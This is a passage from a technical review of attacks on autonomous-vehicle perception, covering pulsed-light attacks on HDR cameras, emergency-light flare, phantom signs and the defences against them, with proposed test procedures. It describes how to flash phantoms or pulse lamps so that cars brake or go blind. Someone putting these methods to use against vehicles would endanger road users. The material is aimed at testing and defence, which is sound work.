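There is reason to doubt the inference for traffic signs because the light pattern has to repeat once per frame to keep the stripes in place, which is 30 times a second for this camera. Unless the pattern is well balanced over that period, the light also contains a 30 Hz component, which is well below the fusion threshold. Guo and colleagues mention noticeable flicker at the frame rate as something to avoid. A tester therefore has to measure the whole light pattern, not just its fastest changes, to determine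 whether people can see the flicker.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

A single exposure cannot show both a dark road and a bright headlamp well. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a method called temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and the long ones preserve it in dark areas. Merging works only if the light stays roughly the same throughout the sequence.

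In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) pointed a pulsed lamp at a camera that merges several exposures into one picture. A long exposure usually catches more of a pulse than a short one, so the exposures imply different scene brightnesses. Suppose three exposures would each imply a brightness of 10, but a pulse raises the estimate from the longest one to 100. If the camera weights them equally, the merged estimate is 40, and the software may darken the picture as though the whole scene had become brighter. If the software discards the overexposed image instead, the remaining images may all be too dark to use.

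The attack targets cameras that take exposures in sequence. Some newer sensors record bright and dark areas at the same time, for example with two light-sensitive elements of different sensitivity in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the attack to work on these sensors, but they did not test any.

The experiment compared the pulsed lamp with no lamp, a steady lamp of matched brightness and a lamp that flashed at random frequencies. These controls matter because any bright light can disturb a camera. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker under the pulsed lamp than under each of the other two lamps.

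| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (single exposure) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

These percentages make the darkening sound worse than it was because they use the steady lamp as the baseline. On the Wyze, a home security camera, the median brightness of the picture was 11.2 units without a lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulsed lamp. A frame as dark as the ordinary night scene would therefore be 84% darker than one under the steady lamp and would count as extreme darkening. Surprisingly, the pulsed lamp did make the median picture darker than it was with no lamp, but only by about a fifth.

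The camera's behaviour is better evidence. The Wyze switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, as it does in poor visibility, in all ten trials with the pulsed lamp and in none of the ten trials with either control. The one-sided 95% confidence limits for how often it does so are a minimum of 74% with the pulsed lamp and a maximum of 26% with each control, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Merging exposures may not cause all of the disturbance. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, which did not merge exposures in this test, produced frames at least 50% darker than the controls 27% and 30% of the time. Automatic exposure or other processing may also react to the pulses.

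The team tested a driving system, the comma 3X, which runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 m in front of the camera. The part of the image containing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, and the pedestrian's contrast increased.

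OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under the pulsed lamp it displayed neither. The vehicle test had no steady-light control, so a steady lamp that bright and close might have had the same effect. Domeke and colleagues say they did not establish that detection, planning or control failed.

Distance and daylight limited the attack. In simulation, the daytime effect stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings, while at night the image could go almost black. The attack works even if people can see the lamp, and a driver facing a bright lamp at night would see it even if the flicker was invisible.

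The team also tried discarding any exposure that was inconsistent with the others before merging them. In 756 simulated night scenes, the method identified the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in picture brightness fell from 60% to 13%. However, the simulations corrupted only the longest exposure, so the method was not tested with corruption in another exposure or in more than one. The unoptimised program also took 109 ms per picture, more than three frame periods at 30 frames a second.

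### Flashing lights that people see and detectors do not tolerate

People easily see the lights on emergency vehicles, but object detectors struggle to detect the vehicles themselves when the lights are on. Feldman and colleagues began their study after 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. In their Tesla footage, described earlier, detectors' confidence in detecting a parked car sometimes fell from above 0.9 to below 0.4 once its emergency lights were on.

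They collected footage from seven driver-assistance systems: the Tesla, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five inexpensive dashboard cameras with warning functions. They then ran four open-source detectors on the recordings, so the study doesn't show how the systems' own detectors would have responded.

The cause appears to be lens flare, stray light that scatters inside the camera and changes the car's colours in the image. In two frames from the Tesla, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. For one set of lights, a photodiode measured a peak at about 1.3 Hz, and the confidence of all four detectors varied at the same frequency. Each cycle lasts about three quarters of a second, far too long for the eye to blend the flashes into steady light.

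The type of light made a large difference. The detector Faster R-CNN gave the car a score of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames with one set of blue lights, but its score fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a blue and red set. The problem occurred mainly in the dark, as scores stayed high in daylight. Changing the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference, but longer exposures made the scores less stable. A long exposure therefore protects a camera against fast stripes but makes it more vulnerable to flare.

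Feldman and colleagues also added three trackers to Faster R-CNN and found that none of them compensated for the lost detections. Their graphs show that the confidence scores kept fluctuating, which does not necessarily mean that the trackers lost the car. If the score falls below the cut-off for a continuous fifth of each 1.3 Hz cycle, the gap lasts about 150 ms. A tracker that keeps an object for two seconds after its last detection would bridge this gap if it had already confirmed the car. To find out whether the braking software would lose the car, a tester needs to record how long the car is missing from the tracker's list.

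The proposed fix, Caracetamol, has two branches. The first runs the original detector on the original image, to preserve its detections. The second removes the flare with a neural network, then runs a copy of the detector retrained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights. The system combines the detections from both. The next table gives the second branch's results on real videos of emergency vehicles.

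| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Frames with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% |

The gain depends on the detector and the cut-off. For YOLOv3, the share of scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so this branch alone would perform worse in a system with a strict cut-off. For Faster R-CNN, retraining without flare removal gave an average of 0.80, and cleaning the image added only 0.01. The flare remover takes 4 or 5 ms per image on a powerful graphics card, while three of the four existing methods the team tried took at least 40 ms.

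The evaluation measured detection confidence for real vehicles but not the rate of false detections. Combining two detectors in this way can add objects but not remove them, so the system could report a phantom that fools either detector. Testers should therefore check the repaired system with phantoms as well as emergency vehicles.

None of this establishes why the Teslas crashed. Feldman and colleagues note that driver distraction had already been identified as a primary cause, and they had no access to the cars' recordings. They point out that flare does not explain why the radar failed to prevent the collisions. The US regulator told them it knew of assistance systems that had responded badly to flashing lights, which fits their hypothesis but does not confirm the mechanism.

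### A procedure for flicker tests

A flicker test has more variables than a test with single flashes, and several affect people and cameras differently.

| Variable | Effect on people | Effect on cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Fast flicker is harder to see when the eyes are still | Determines how many stripes appear and whether they drift between frames |
| Modulation depth | Deeper flicker is easier to see | Deeper flicker gives stronger stripes and larger differences between exposures |
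| Duty cycle | At equal average brightness, short pulses are easier to see | Short pulses make rows and exposures differ more |
| Exposure time | None | Long exposures blur stripes but can make flare worse |
| Ambient light | Dilutes the flicker, but a brighter scene raises the fusion threshold | Weakens all the effects described here |
| Eye movement | Can reveal a small lamp that flickers very fast | None |

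The tester first records the light with a photodiode at a sampling rate at least ten times the highest frequency of interest. The recording should span many camera frames so it also captures slow components. The tester should measure both the lamp and the surface it lights, because a viewer could notice flicker in either.

The human test uses the two-interval choice described earlier, but replaces the blank with a steady light of the same colour and average brightness. At each frequency, the tester varies the modulation depth and fits a psychometric function to the answers.

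Viewers should do this in three ways: while looking at a fixed point, while moving their gaze back and forth past the lamp, and while looking freely at a realistic scene. The sign should have its normal print, the lamp should be visible if it would be visible on the road, and the room should be as bright as the road at the time of day under study. Some trials should place the light away from the centre of view. Flashing light can trigger seizures in some people, so the tester must screen participants for photosensitive epilepsy.

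A viewer who scores at chance under all these conditions probably cannot see the flicker, though the number of trials limits how certain this is. Scoring above chance shows only that the viewer can detect the flicker during the test, and a busy driver might still not notice it. Only a surprise trial can measure whether people notice the flicker when they don't expect it.

The camera test uses the same light and distances. The tester records the type of shutter, whether the camera merges exposures, and the exposure time of every frame if the system provides it. Automatic exposure should stay on in the main test, since it is on in traffic, but a few runs at fixed exposures help explain the results. Every condition needs three controls: no lamp, a steady lamp of the same average brightness, and a lamp with the same pulses at irregular intervals. If the steady lamp causes the same failure, the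 cause is glare rather than flicker.

For each run, the tester reports the share of frames with an error, the largest number of consecutive frames with the same wrong label, the longest gap in the tracker's list, and whether the car did anything wrong. The car should approach at several speeds, in daylight, at dusk and at night, and the starting point of the light pattern should vary randomly between runs.

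The tester can then compare people and cameras at each combination of frequency, modulation depth, duty cycle and ambient light. A hidden attack requires a combination at which the car fails and viewers detect the flicker no better than chance, even when they move their eyes. For visible lights, such as those on emergency vehicles, the human threshold is irrelevant, and the system has to detect the vehicle however the lights flash.

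## Making a driving system ignore brief false images, and the cost

A defence can shift a car's response curve or flatten it. Making the software wait for more frames shifts the curve to the right, so a phantom has to stay on the screen longer to trigger a response. The curve flattens if the software can tell a picture from an object, because the car then responds to few phantoms of any duration. Either change can also make the car respond late to real objects, or not at all.

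### Waiting for more frames

Each extra frame that a confirmation rule requires raises the machine response threshold by one frame period and delays the response to a real object by the same amount. At 36 frames a second, the delay is 28 ms, during which a car travels 0.4 m at 50 km/h and 1 m at 130 km/h. The last column of the table is for a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it has confirmed a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead.

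| Wait | Travel at 50 km/h | Travel at 130 km/h | Outcome for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0 m | Car stops 2.9 m short |
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | 3.6 m | Car stops 1.6 m short |
| 200 ms | 2.8 m | 7.2 m | Car stops 0.2 m short |
| 416 ms | 5.8 m | 15 m | Impact at 24 km/h |
| 800 ms | 11.1 m | 28.9 m | Impact at 41 km/h |

These figures exclude computing time. In *PhyScout*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) measured 208 ms between a false detection and the resulting control command in Apollo, which adds 2.9 m of travel at 50 km/h.

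A stop sign allows a longer wait because the camera can often read it well before the car has to brake. Stopping gently from 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes 32 m, and a 416 ms wait raises this to 38 m. A car that reads the sign from 60 m still stops at the line. Even if a lorry hides the sign until the car is 35 m away, the wait only raises the braking needed from 2.8 to 3.3 m/s².

The delay can grow much faster than the number of consecutive detections required. If the detector misses one frame in ten at random, seven detections in a row take 11 frames on average, but fourteen take 34, or nearly a second. A rule that accepts seven detections in any ten frames has a 99% chance of confirming a real object within ten frames, compared with 62% for seven in a row, and a phantom must still be detected seven times to be accepted.

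Making a car wait before it responds does not stop a phantom that lasts longer than the wait. An attacker who learns that a car now waits 800 ms can show the sign for a second. More drivers might then notice it, but Wood and Simons' results suggest that the increase could be small. Confirmation rules work best against random detector errors, which rarely recur in the same place frame after frame.

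A manufacturer choosing a wait of length w is in effect trying to minimise

K(w) = A × S(w) × C_f + R × C_l(w)

- A is how often the car meets a phantom, and S(w) is the share of phantoms that last long enough to pass the rule.
- C_f is the average cost of a false response.
- R is how often the car meets a real hazard, and C_l(w) is the average cost of responding to it late.

If attackers adapt, S stays close to 1, so a longer wait increases the second term without reducing the first. Real pedestrians are also far more common than phantoms, so even a small increase in C_l carries a large weight.

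The wait can depend on distance. In *RACF* (2026), a small research car brakes based on accumulated stop-sign detections and the estimated distance to the sign. In the tests, an adversarial patch appears over the sign for 0.5 to 3 seconds around the time of braking. Braking delay is averaged over successful stops only, so a tester should read it together with the share of runs in which the car stopped.

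The system could also brake immediately and release the brakes if the object proves false. Braking at 8 m/s² for 125 ms reduces speed by only 3.6 km/h, so a short phantom would cause a jolt instead of a stop. But the software would have to drop the object as soon as it vanished. If it kept the object for the two seconds that Jia and colleagues cite, a car braking from 50 km/h would stop completely. Dropping objects quickly is also dangerous, because the tracker would drop a child who passes behind a parked van.

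### GhostBusters

*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023) describes GhostBusters, a countermeasure Nassi and colleagues proposed for checking from the camera image whether a detected sign is real. When the object detector finds a sign, the software crops the sign and its surroundings from the image and passes them to four small neural networks.

| Network | What it receives | What suggests a phantom |
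|---|---|---|
| Light | The brightness of each pixel of the sign | The sign gives off more light than a real one reflects |
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A sign would not normally stand there |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves show through |
| Depth | The movement of each part of the picture between frames | The sign and its background move as one flat surface |

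A fifth network combines the internal activations of the other four to decide whether the sign is real. These activations contain more detail than four yes-or-no verdicts would.

The team filmed real signs from a car on city streets at night, then drove past phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. They used 20,432 of the resulting images for training and 5,108 for testing. They trained the context network on another 20,658 road images with the centre blanked out.

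The system caught 99.4% of phantoms at a decision threshold that rejected no real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, missing four times as many. The check took 1.2 ms per sign on a powerful graphics card, but the depth network also needs an earlier frame for comparison.

Phantoms fooled seven sign detectors 81.2% to 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and the team reports a success rate of 0.01% with it. The 0.01% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. If 0.6% of phantoms escape the check, attacks should succeed about 0.5% of the time, and even one success in 5,108 images would give a single detector a rate of 0.02%. A different decision threshold might explain part of the discrepancy. The team also says the success rate fell from about 90% to below 1% on average, which is a safer figure.

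The false-positive rate of zero is similarly uncertain. If half the test images showed real signs, zero errors would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.12%, or about one real sign in 850. Because the team tuned the threshold to produce zero errors, the rate on new roads could be higher.

The team tested each of the four networks alone and in every combination of three to find out whether all four were necessary. The full set performed best, and adding a network helped in most cases. The four networks gave conflicting answers on 90% of images, which suggests that they rely on different evidence. The team also attacked GhostBusters with eight existing methods of altering images to fool networks, using full knowledge of how the system worked. The combined system was more accurate than the individual networks by over 50% on average.

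All these results come from the team's own recordings. If neighbouring frames from the same drive appeared in both the training and test sets, the networks may have relied partly on recognising the places. The phantoms were projections seen at night. A digital billboard is bright and smooth, so the surface network would detect no bricks or leaves in it. The depth network gets little useful information from any road sign, because real signs are flat too. Depth should help more with pedestrians and cars, but the evaluation covered only signs.

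GhostBusters lowers the response curve at every duration, so it can stop a phantom that stays up for a minute. Unlike the repair for emergency lights, it can only remove detections, so its main danger is that the car will ignore a real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, another image filter, NutNet, partly blocked false signs but reduced detection of genuine ones to 4%. A third filter, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections but seemed to offer the least protection.

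### Checks across several frames

A system can also check whether an object behaves plausibly from one frame to the next. PhyScout, which Xu and colleagues built, finds corners and edges in the image and calculates their three-dimensional positions from successive frames. When the object detector reports an obstacle at a certain distance, PhyScout places the points inside the obstacle's outline at that distance and predicts where they should appear. If the points belong to a distant kerb, the prediction doesn't match the image.

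In simulation, PhyScout flagged a false obstacle in 55 ms, within the 208 ms that the Apollo driving software needed to act on it. PhyScout runs alongside the driving software, so it does not delay the response to real objects, but it can cancel that response by mistake.

Xu and colleagues created the false obstacle by changing Apollo's internal messages, so the camera image contained no phantom. A picture on a billboard could be harder to detect. If the car estimates distance from a sign's apparent size, it would place an undersized stop sign well behind the screen, and the mismatch would reveal the fake, but a full-size picture would produce no mismatch.

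They also tested PhyScout on a small vehicle moving at 1 m/s towards printed stop signs. It detected every sign with an adversarial pattern, in 76 to 81 ms, and raised no false alarms for ordinary signs. They describe twenty trials with three ordinary signs each. Even if all sixty presentations were independent, this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%.

PercepGuard, the system in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks whether an object's movement matches its label. It detected 99% of attacks designed to evade it, with a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate is far too high for a car that ignores whatever the system flags, because the car would ignore one real object in twenty. If one tracked object in a million is an attack, only about one alarm in 50,000 is correct.

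In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) detect misclassified objects using their appearance, movement and relations to other objects, such as whether vehicles slow down at a stop sign. They report detecting and correcting over 99% of misclassified objects, including in road tests with a Tesla Model 3, but call the system "not bulletproof" against attackers who know how it works. PercepGuard and PhySense both look for real objects with the wrong label, so these results may not carry over to a phantom stop sign, which has the right label.

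*AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to find inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. Two cameras would record the same phantom on a billboard, so the classifier could detect it only by its sudden appearance. That is poor evidence of an attack, because a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears suddenly.

An older study tested such checks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) inserted a false vehicle about 8 m ahead in each of 362 frames. Comparing predicted and detected positions gave a detection rate of over 98% and a recall of 91%. Each false vehicle lasted for a single frame, so the result does not show what happens when one persists. *PHANTOM* (2025), a study of road paintings that look like vehicles from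 one angle, states that filters based on predicted motion fail during abrupt manoeuvres.

### Agreement between sensors

A projected pedestrian has no depth, so radar or lidar should find nothing where the camera detects a person. The Tesla Model X that Nassi and colleagues tested had forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, yet it braked for a projected pedestrian. Based on this behaviour, Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on the camera even if the other sensors detect nothing. But a car that did not use radar to check for pedestrians would behave the same way.

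A car that responds to either sensor misses fewer pedestrians than one that requires both to agree. Suppose that the camera detects 98% of real pedestrians and the radar 80%, and that their misses are independent. A car that responds to either sensor misses 0.4% of pedestrians, while one that requires both misses 21.6%. In this example, requiring agreement stops the car from reacting to a false image that only the camera detects, but it also makes the car miss 54 times as many real pedestrians.

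Radar helps little with signs because it cannot detect what they show. A billboard also returns a radar echo, as did the television in the demonstration where the Tesla stopped for an advertisement, so checking only for a solid object would have confirmed that phantom.

A driving system that combines sensors may still rely too heavily on one of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for finding objects and three for estimating distance. Disturbing the camera image made both tasks much harder, while disturbing the radar data had smaller effects. They attribute this to the models' heavy dependence on the camera. Their camera attacks blurred or distorted the image without adding a false object, so the study did not measure how often the models would accept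 one as real.

Lidar can also detect objects that are not there. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested a mirror that made a simulated car's lidar detect a nonexistent vehicle. The car stopped in all ten runs at each of two mirror angles and in none of the comparison runs. At one of the angles, the car did not stop when the mirror was in place but its reflection was switched off, so the reflection was responsible. The proposed filter removed over 98% of the false laser points at both angles. The ten runs differed only in the timing of the software's start-up, so they provide little evidence about other roads.

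Cars could also check one another's detections. A car that passes the billboard two seconds later would record an ordinary advertisement and could contradict the first car's report, but the first car may have braked by then. *PHANTOM* notes that agreement among vehicles and roadside units limits false detections but takes time. Nassi and colleagues expect such communication to reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks without eliminating them.

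### Sign maps and signed signs

A car with a database of real sign locations can reject a stop sign on a billboard, however long the image is displayed. Nassi and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a navigation app such as Waze could build the database from drivers' reports. The car would need an internet connection for updates, and an attacker who falsified its satellite position could make it look up the wrong location.

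Temporary signs are the main difficulty. A road crew may put up a 50 km/h sign in the morning and remove it in the afternoon, and police may place a stop sign at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. A car that ignores every sign missing from its map will ignore these too, even where workers may be standing in the road, but if it accepts every unmapped sign, the map offers no protection against phantoms.

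A compromise is to let an unmapped sign make the car more cautious but never less. The car could slow gently for an unmapped 50 sign while it gathers more frames, but not speed up for an unmapped 90. A car with this rule would have rejected the false limit in the drone demonstration, though an attacker could still slow traffic.

The same study proposes putting a machine-readable code on each sign, containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature that an attacker cannot forge. In principle, road crews could also print these codes on temporary signs. But until every sign has a code, cars must also accept signs without one, so an attacker can show a sign without a code. The study also suggests that cars use lidar to check that signs are three-dimensional. This defeats a projection, but an attacker can still put up a solid fake sign.

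### Which defence suits which object

The harm from a false response and from a late one varies so much between objects that no single rule suits them all.

| Object | Cost of a false response | Cost of a late response | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping out | Hard braking and a possible rear-end collision | Injury or death | Short wait, with a fast depth check while braking begins |
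| Stationary vehicle ahead | Hard braking, most dangerous on a motorway | High-speed collision | Short wait, with radar and lidar as supporting evidence |
| Stop sign | A stop in moving traffic | Small if the sign is visible from afar, severe if the car enters the junction | Longer wait, image check and map, with gentle braking in the meantime |
| Lower speed limit | Unnecessary slowing | A few more metres at the old speed | Longer wait and gradual slowing, even if the sign is not on the map |
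| Higher speed limit | Driving too fast for the road | A slightly longer journey | Long wait and agreement with the map |

When the system detects a pedestrian, the depth check should be able to cancel braking only if there is positive evidence that the figure is a flat picture, such as points that lie on the road surface. A missing radar echo is not enough, since the radar may have failed to detect a real person. When the system detects a sign showing a higher speed limit, the car can instead reject it if any check is inconclusive.

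## Writing a safety test from the two thresholds

Tesla's reply to the Ben-Gurion team relied on an attentive driver. If that driver is an adequate safeguard, a test with brief phantoms adds little. Critics argue that supervision is not enough to keep the car safe, because the car reacts to images the driver does not notice, so the driver cannot anticipate or explain the reaction.

### Why supervision might fail

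The Ben-Gurion team measured how a Tesla responds to brief signs, but nobody has measured how many drivers fail to notice them. Wood and Simons' results with the unexpected cross suggest that many would miss them.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, keeps the driver responsible throughout, and requires the car to check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. According to its introduction, such monitoring cannot yet directly detect "cognitive disengagement". People can look straight at an unexpected object without noticing it, so a driver could pass these checks and still miss the phantom.

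Even a driver who sees the phantom may not expect the car to brake, because they may not know that a car might obey a sign in an advertisement. Supervision can still help, because a surprised driver can respond to sudden braking without knowing what caused it.

### The time available to override

Under Regulation No 171, a driver can override the system with the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. After a false stop, the accelerator is the obvious choice, and the main danger is being hit by the car behind.

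Suppose that the car brakes at a rate a, and the driver cancels the braking after t seconds and holds the new speed. The car behind brakes at the same rate, but starts r seconds later. It therefore spends r seconds longer at the old speed, which is higher than the new one by a × t. The gap between the cars shrinks by

a × t × r

The table assumes emergency braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h and a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react.

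| Override after | Speed lost | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 14 km/h | 6 m |
| 1 s | 29 km/h | 12 m |
| 1.5 s | 43 km/h | 18 m |
| No override | 50 km/h | 21 m |

At 50 km/h, a car following one second behind is 14 m back, so the first driver has to override the braking within about 1.2 seconds. With gentler braking at 3 m/s², the limit rises to 3.1 seconds. If the second car follows two seconds behind, it can stop in time even without an override.

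In those 1.2 seconds, the driver has to feel the braking, look for a cause, decide there is none and move a foot to the accelerator. In the dashcam experiment by Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, older viewers needed to see a hazard for 605 ms just to choose which way to steer. Some drivers may override the braking in time, but doing so is hard.

Drivers may also be right not to try to override an unexplained emergency stop. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 such stops are false, and the other 200 are for real hazards that the driver has missed. A driver who always overrides avoids 800 needless stops but drives on towards 200 hazards. Hitting a pedestrian is so much worse than a needless stop that letting the car brake could be the better policy. Only a driver who noticed the phantom has a reason to override.

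The case against relying on the driver's supervision is therefore strong for emergency braking in close traffic, but weaker for a false speed limit or a gentle stop, because the driver has more time and a mistaken override does less harm.

### Drivers who see the sign and ignore it

A driver who notices a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement does not stop for it. One view is therefore that the car's real weakness is that it cannot judge context, and a short display only helps an attacker hide the image.

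Printed advertisements fooled the Mobileye, and a Tesla stopped for a Burger King sign, though none of these images was brief. If a manufacturer made its car wait longer before responding, the car could pass a test that used only short flashes and still stop for restaurant signs. The test therefore has to include images that stay visible throughout the car's approach.

Duration still matters because a driver who saw the phantom knows that the braking is false and can describe the image to an investigator. It also matters for defences that compare several frames, since a short flash appears in fewer frames.

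### What the regulations require

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules do not cover driver assistance, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries adopted identical rules under two treaties. The 1958 treaty lets manufacturers sell a car produced in one member country in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, under which the United States, Canada and China voted for the rules, has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, had asked for public comments on the draft, partly to decide how the draft might relate to future US action.

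The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of those countries object, it takes effect after six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The EU already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), whose current version dates from March 2026.

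The new UN rules prescribe no fixed test procedures, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A manufacturer must instead present a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real-world tests, followed by monitoring after the cars are on the road. The manufacturer therefore largely decides whether to test its system with brief phantoms and how long they should last.

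Manufacturers also have some freedom in defining the careful driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for them to explain their method but doesn't treat any one approach as better. The definition hardly matters for phantoms, because a careful driver would drive on whether or not they noticed the stop sign in the advertisement. A car that brakes does worse than that driver, however long the phantom lasts. A test of a driverless car therefore doesn't need a human noticing threshold, which matters mainly for cars that a driver supervises.

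This reasoning compares the car with a driver in one situation, but a manufacturer could instead compare crash rates over all driving. Its car might then pass even if it braked for every phantom, because phantoms are rare. To prevent this, an assessor has to ask for separate evidence on phantoms.

Regulation No 171, which applies to supervised cars, does not mention false images in its introduction or definitions. UNECE defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazard occurs, including hazards due to "external measures". A flash arguably fits that description, in which case the assessment would include the time the driver has to override the system. However, the regulation covers only sustained assistance, so it excludes the momentary emergency braking that a phantom pedestrian can trigger.

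### Safety hazard or security attack

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, while ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation No 155 cover cybersecurity. Phantoms concern both fields. When the Tesla stopped for the Burger King sign, nothing in the car had failed and nobody had attacked it. Someone who deliberately flashes a stop sign exploits the same weakness without having to break into the car's computers. A security team that looks only for intrusions would miss this attack, and a safety team might assume that another team was responsible for it.

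Feldman and colleagues make the same distinction for emergency lights, which can disturb a detector by accident or because an attacker switches them on. They compare this to Rowhammer, a reliability problem in computer memory that attackers later exploited.

A safety assessment can weight each flash duration by how often it occurs, but a security assessment has to use the worst duration. Suppose that a car brakes for 5% of 50 ms flashes, 30% of 100 ms flashes and 90% of 400 ms flashes. If accidental flashes of all three durations are equally common, the car brakes for 42% of them. An attacker will choose 400 ms and succeed 90% of the time.

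Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA and seven manufacturers and report two replies. NHTSA acknowledged problems of this kind in some assistance systems. Tesla wrote that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

Tesla's classification is odd, because an ambulance with its lights on is an ordinary part of traffic. The reply covers only what Tesla rewards outsiders for finding, so its engineers may have investigated the problem anyway. But Mobileye's executives had also denied that accepting a picture of a sign as real was a flaw. A regulator that wants manufacturers to test for phantoms should therefore name them explicitly.

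### Requirements based on what people can see

Some safety requirements start from human perception. Hu and colleagues put the principle in the title of a 2022 paper, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. A tester could apply it by adding blur or fog to pictures of real objects until people no longer recognise them, then requiring the machine to recognise the objects up to that point. The tester could set a requirement for viewing time in the same way. If most people recognise a pedestrian visible for 200 ms between two parked vans, the car should too.

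This rule does not protect against phantoms. A person looking at the right part of a billboard can probably recognise a stop sign shown for 200 ms, so a detector that meets the requirement would recognise it too.

Brief false images need a converse rule, which should apply only to objects that are not there. The car must not brake hard, speed up or swerve for a false object, whether or not a person would see the image. A broader rule that the system should ignore anything a human can't see would be dangerous, because radar may detect a real pedestrian in the dark whom no driver could see, and the car should brake. While the software is still checking, it can respond in a mild and reversible way, for example by slowing gently for a possible stop sign.

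A tester can check both rules by showing the car a real pedestrian for 200 ms in some trials and a phantom for 200 ms in others. The car fails the original rule if it doesn't brake for the pedestrian, and the converse rule if it brakes for the phantom.

### How timing changes the consequences

A false detection can be harmless at one moment and cause a crash at another. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied this at a simulated junction where a self-driving car had to cross a one-way street. Five vehicles on the street had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. The researchers altered the information that the car's perception software passed to its control software, for example by removing a vehicle, adding one that did not exist or delaying the information. They compared 9,661 altered runs with 8,695 baseline runs.

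| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 |
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 |
| Information delayed by 0.29 s | 0.65 | 0.20 to 1.55 |
| Information delayed by 0.58 s | 3.00 | 1.75 to 4.85 |

Collisions occurred in only about 1% of baseline runs, so these ratios are close to ratios of probabilities. A delay of 0.58 seconds roughly tripled the risk of collision, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. However, the interval for the shorter delay is wide and does not rule out a 50% increase.

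Missed vehicles were more dangerous than phantom ones, so defences that delete too many detections could be dangerous. But the scenario probably understates the harm from phantoms, because all the simulated traffic was on the cross street and nothing could hit the car from behind when it braked for one.

The odds of a collision also depended on which approaching vehicle the error concerned. For missed and phantom vehicles combined, errors about the first vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.09, while errors about the third cut them to 0.24 of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the speeds and positions in their scenario. A test that always flashes the phantom at the same point in the approach could therefore miss the dangerous moment.

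None of these results gives a threshold for a flash. The intermittent errors could switch on or off about every 14.5 ms, so they flickered instead of lasting for a set time. A tester could adapt the method by adding a phantom for exactly 100, 200 or 400 ms at different points in the approach.

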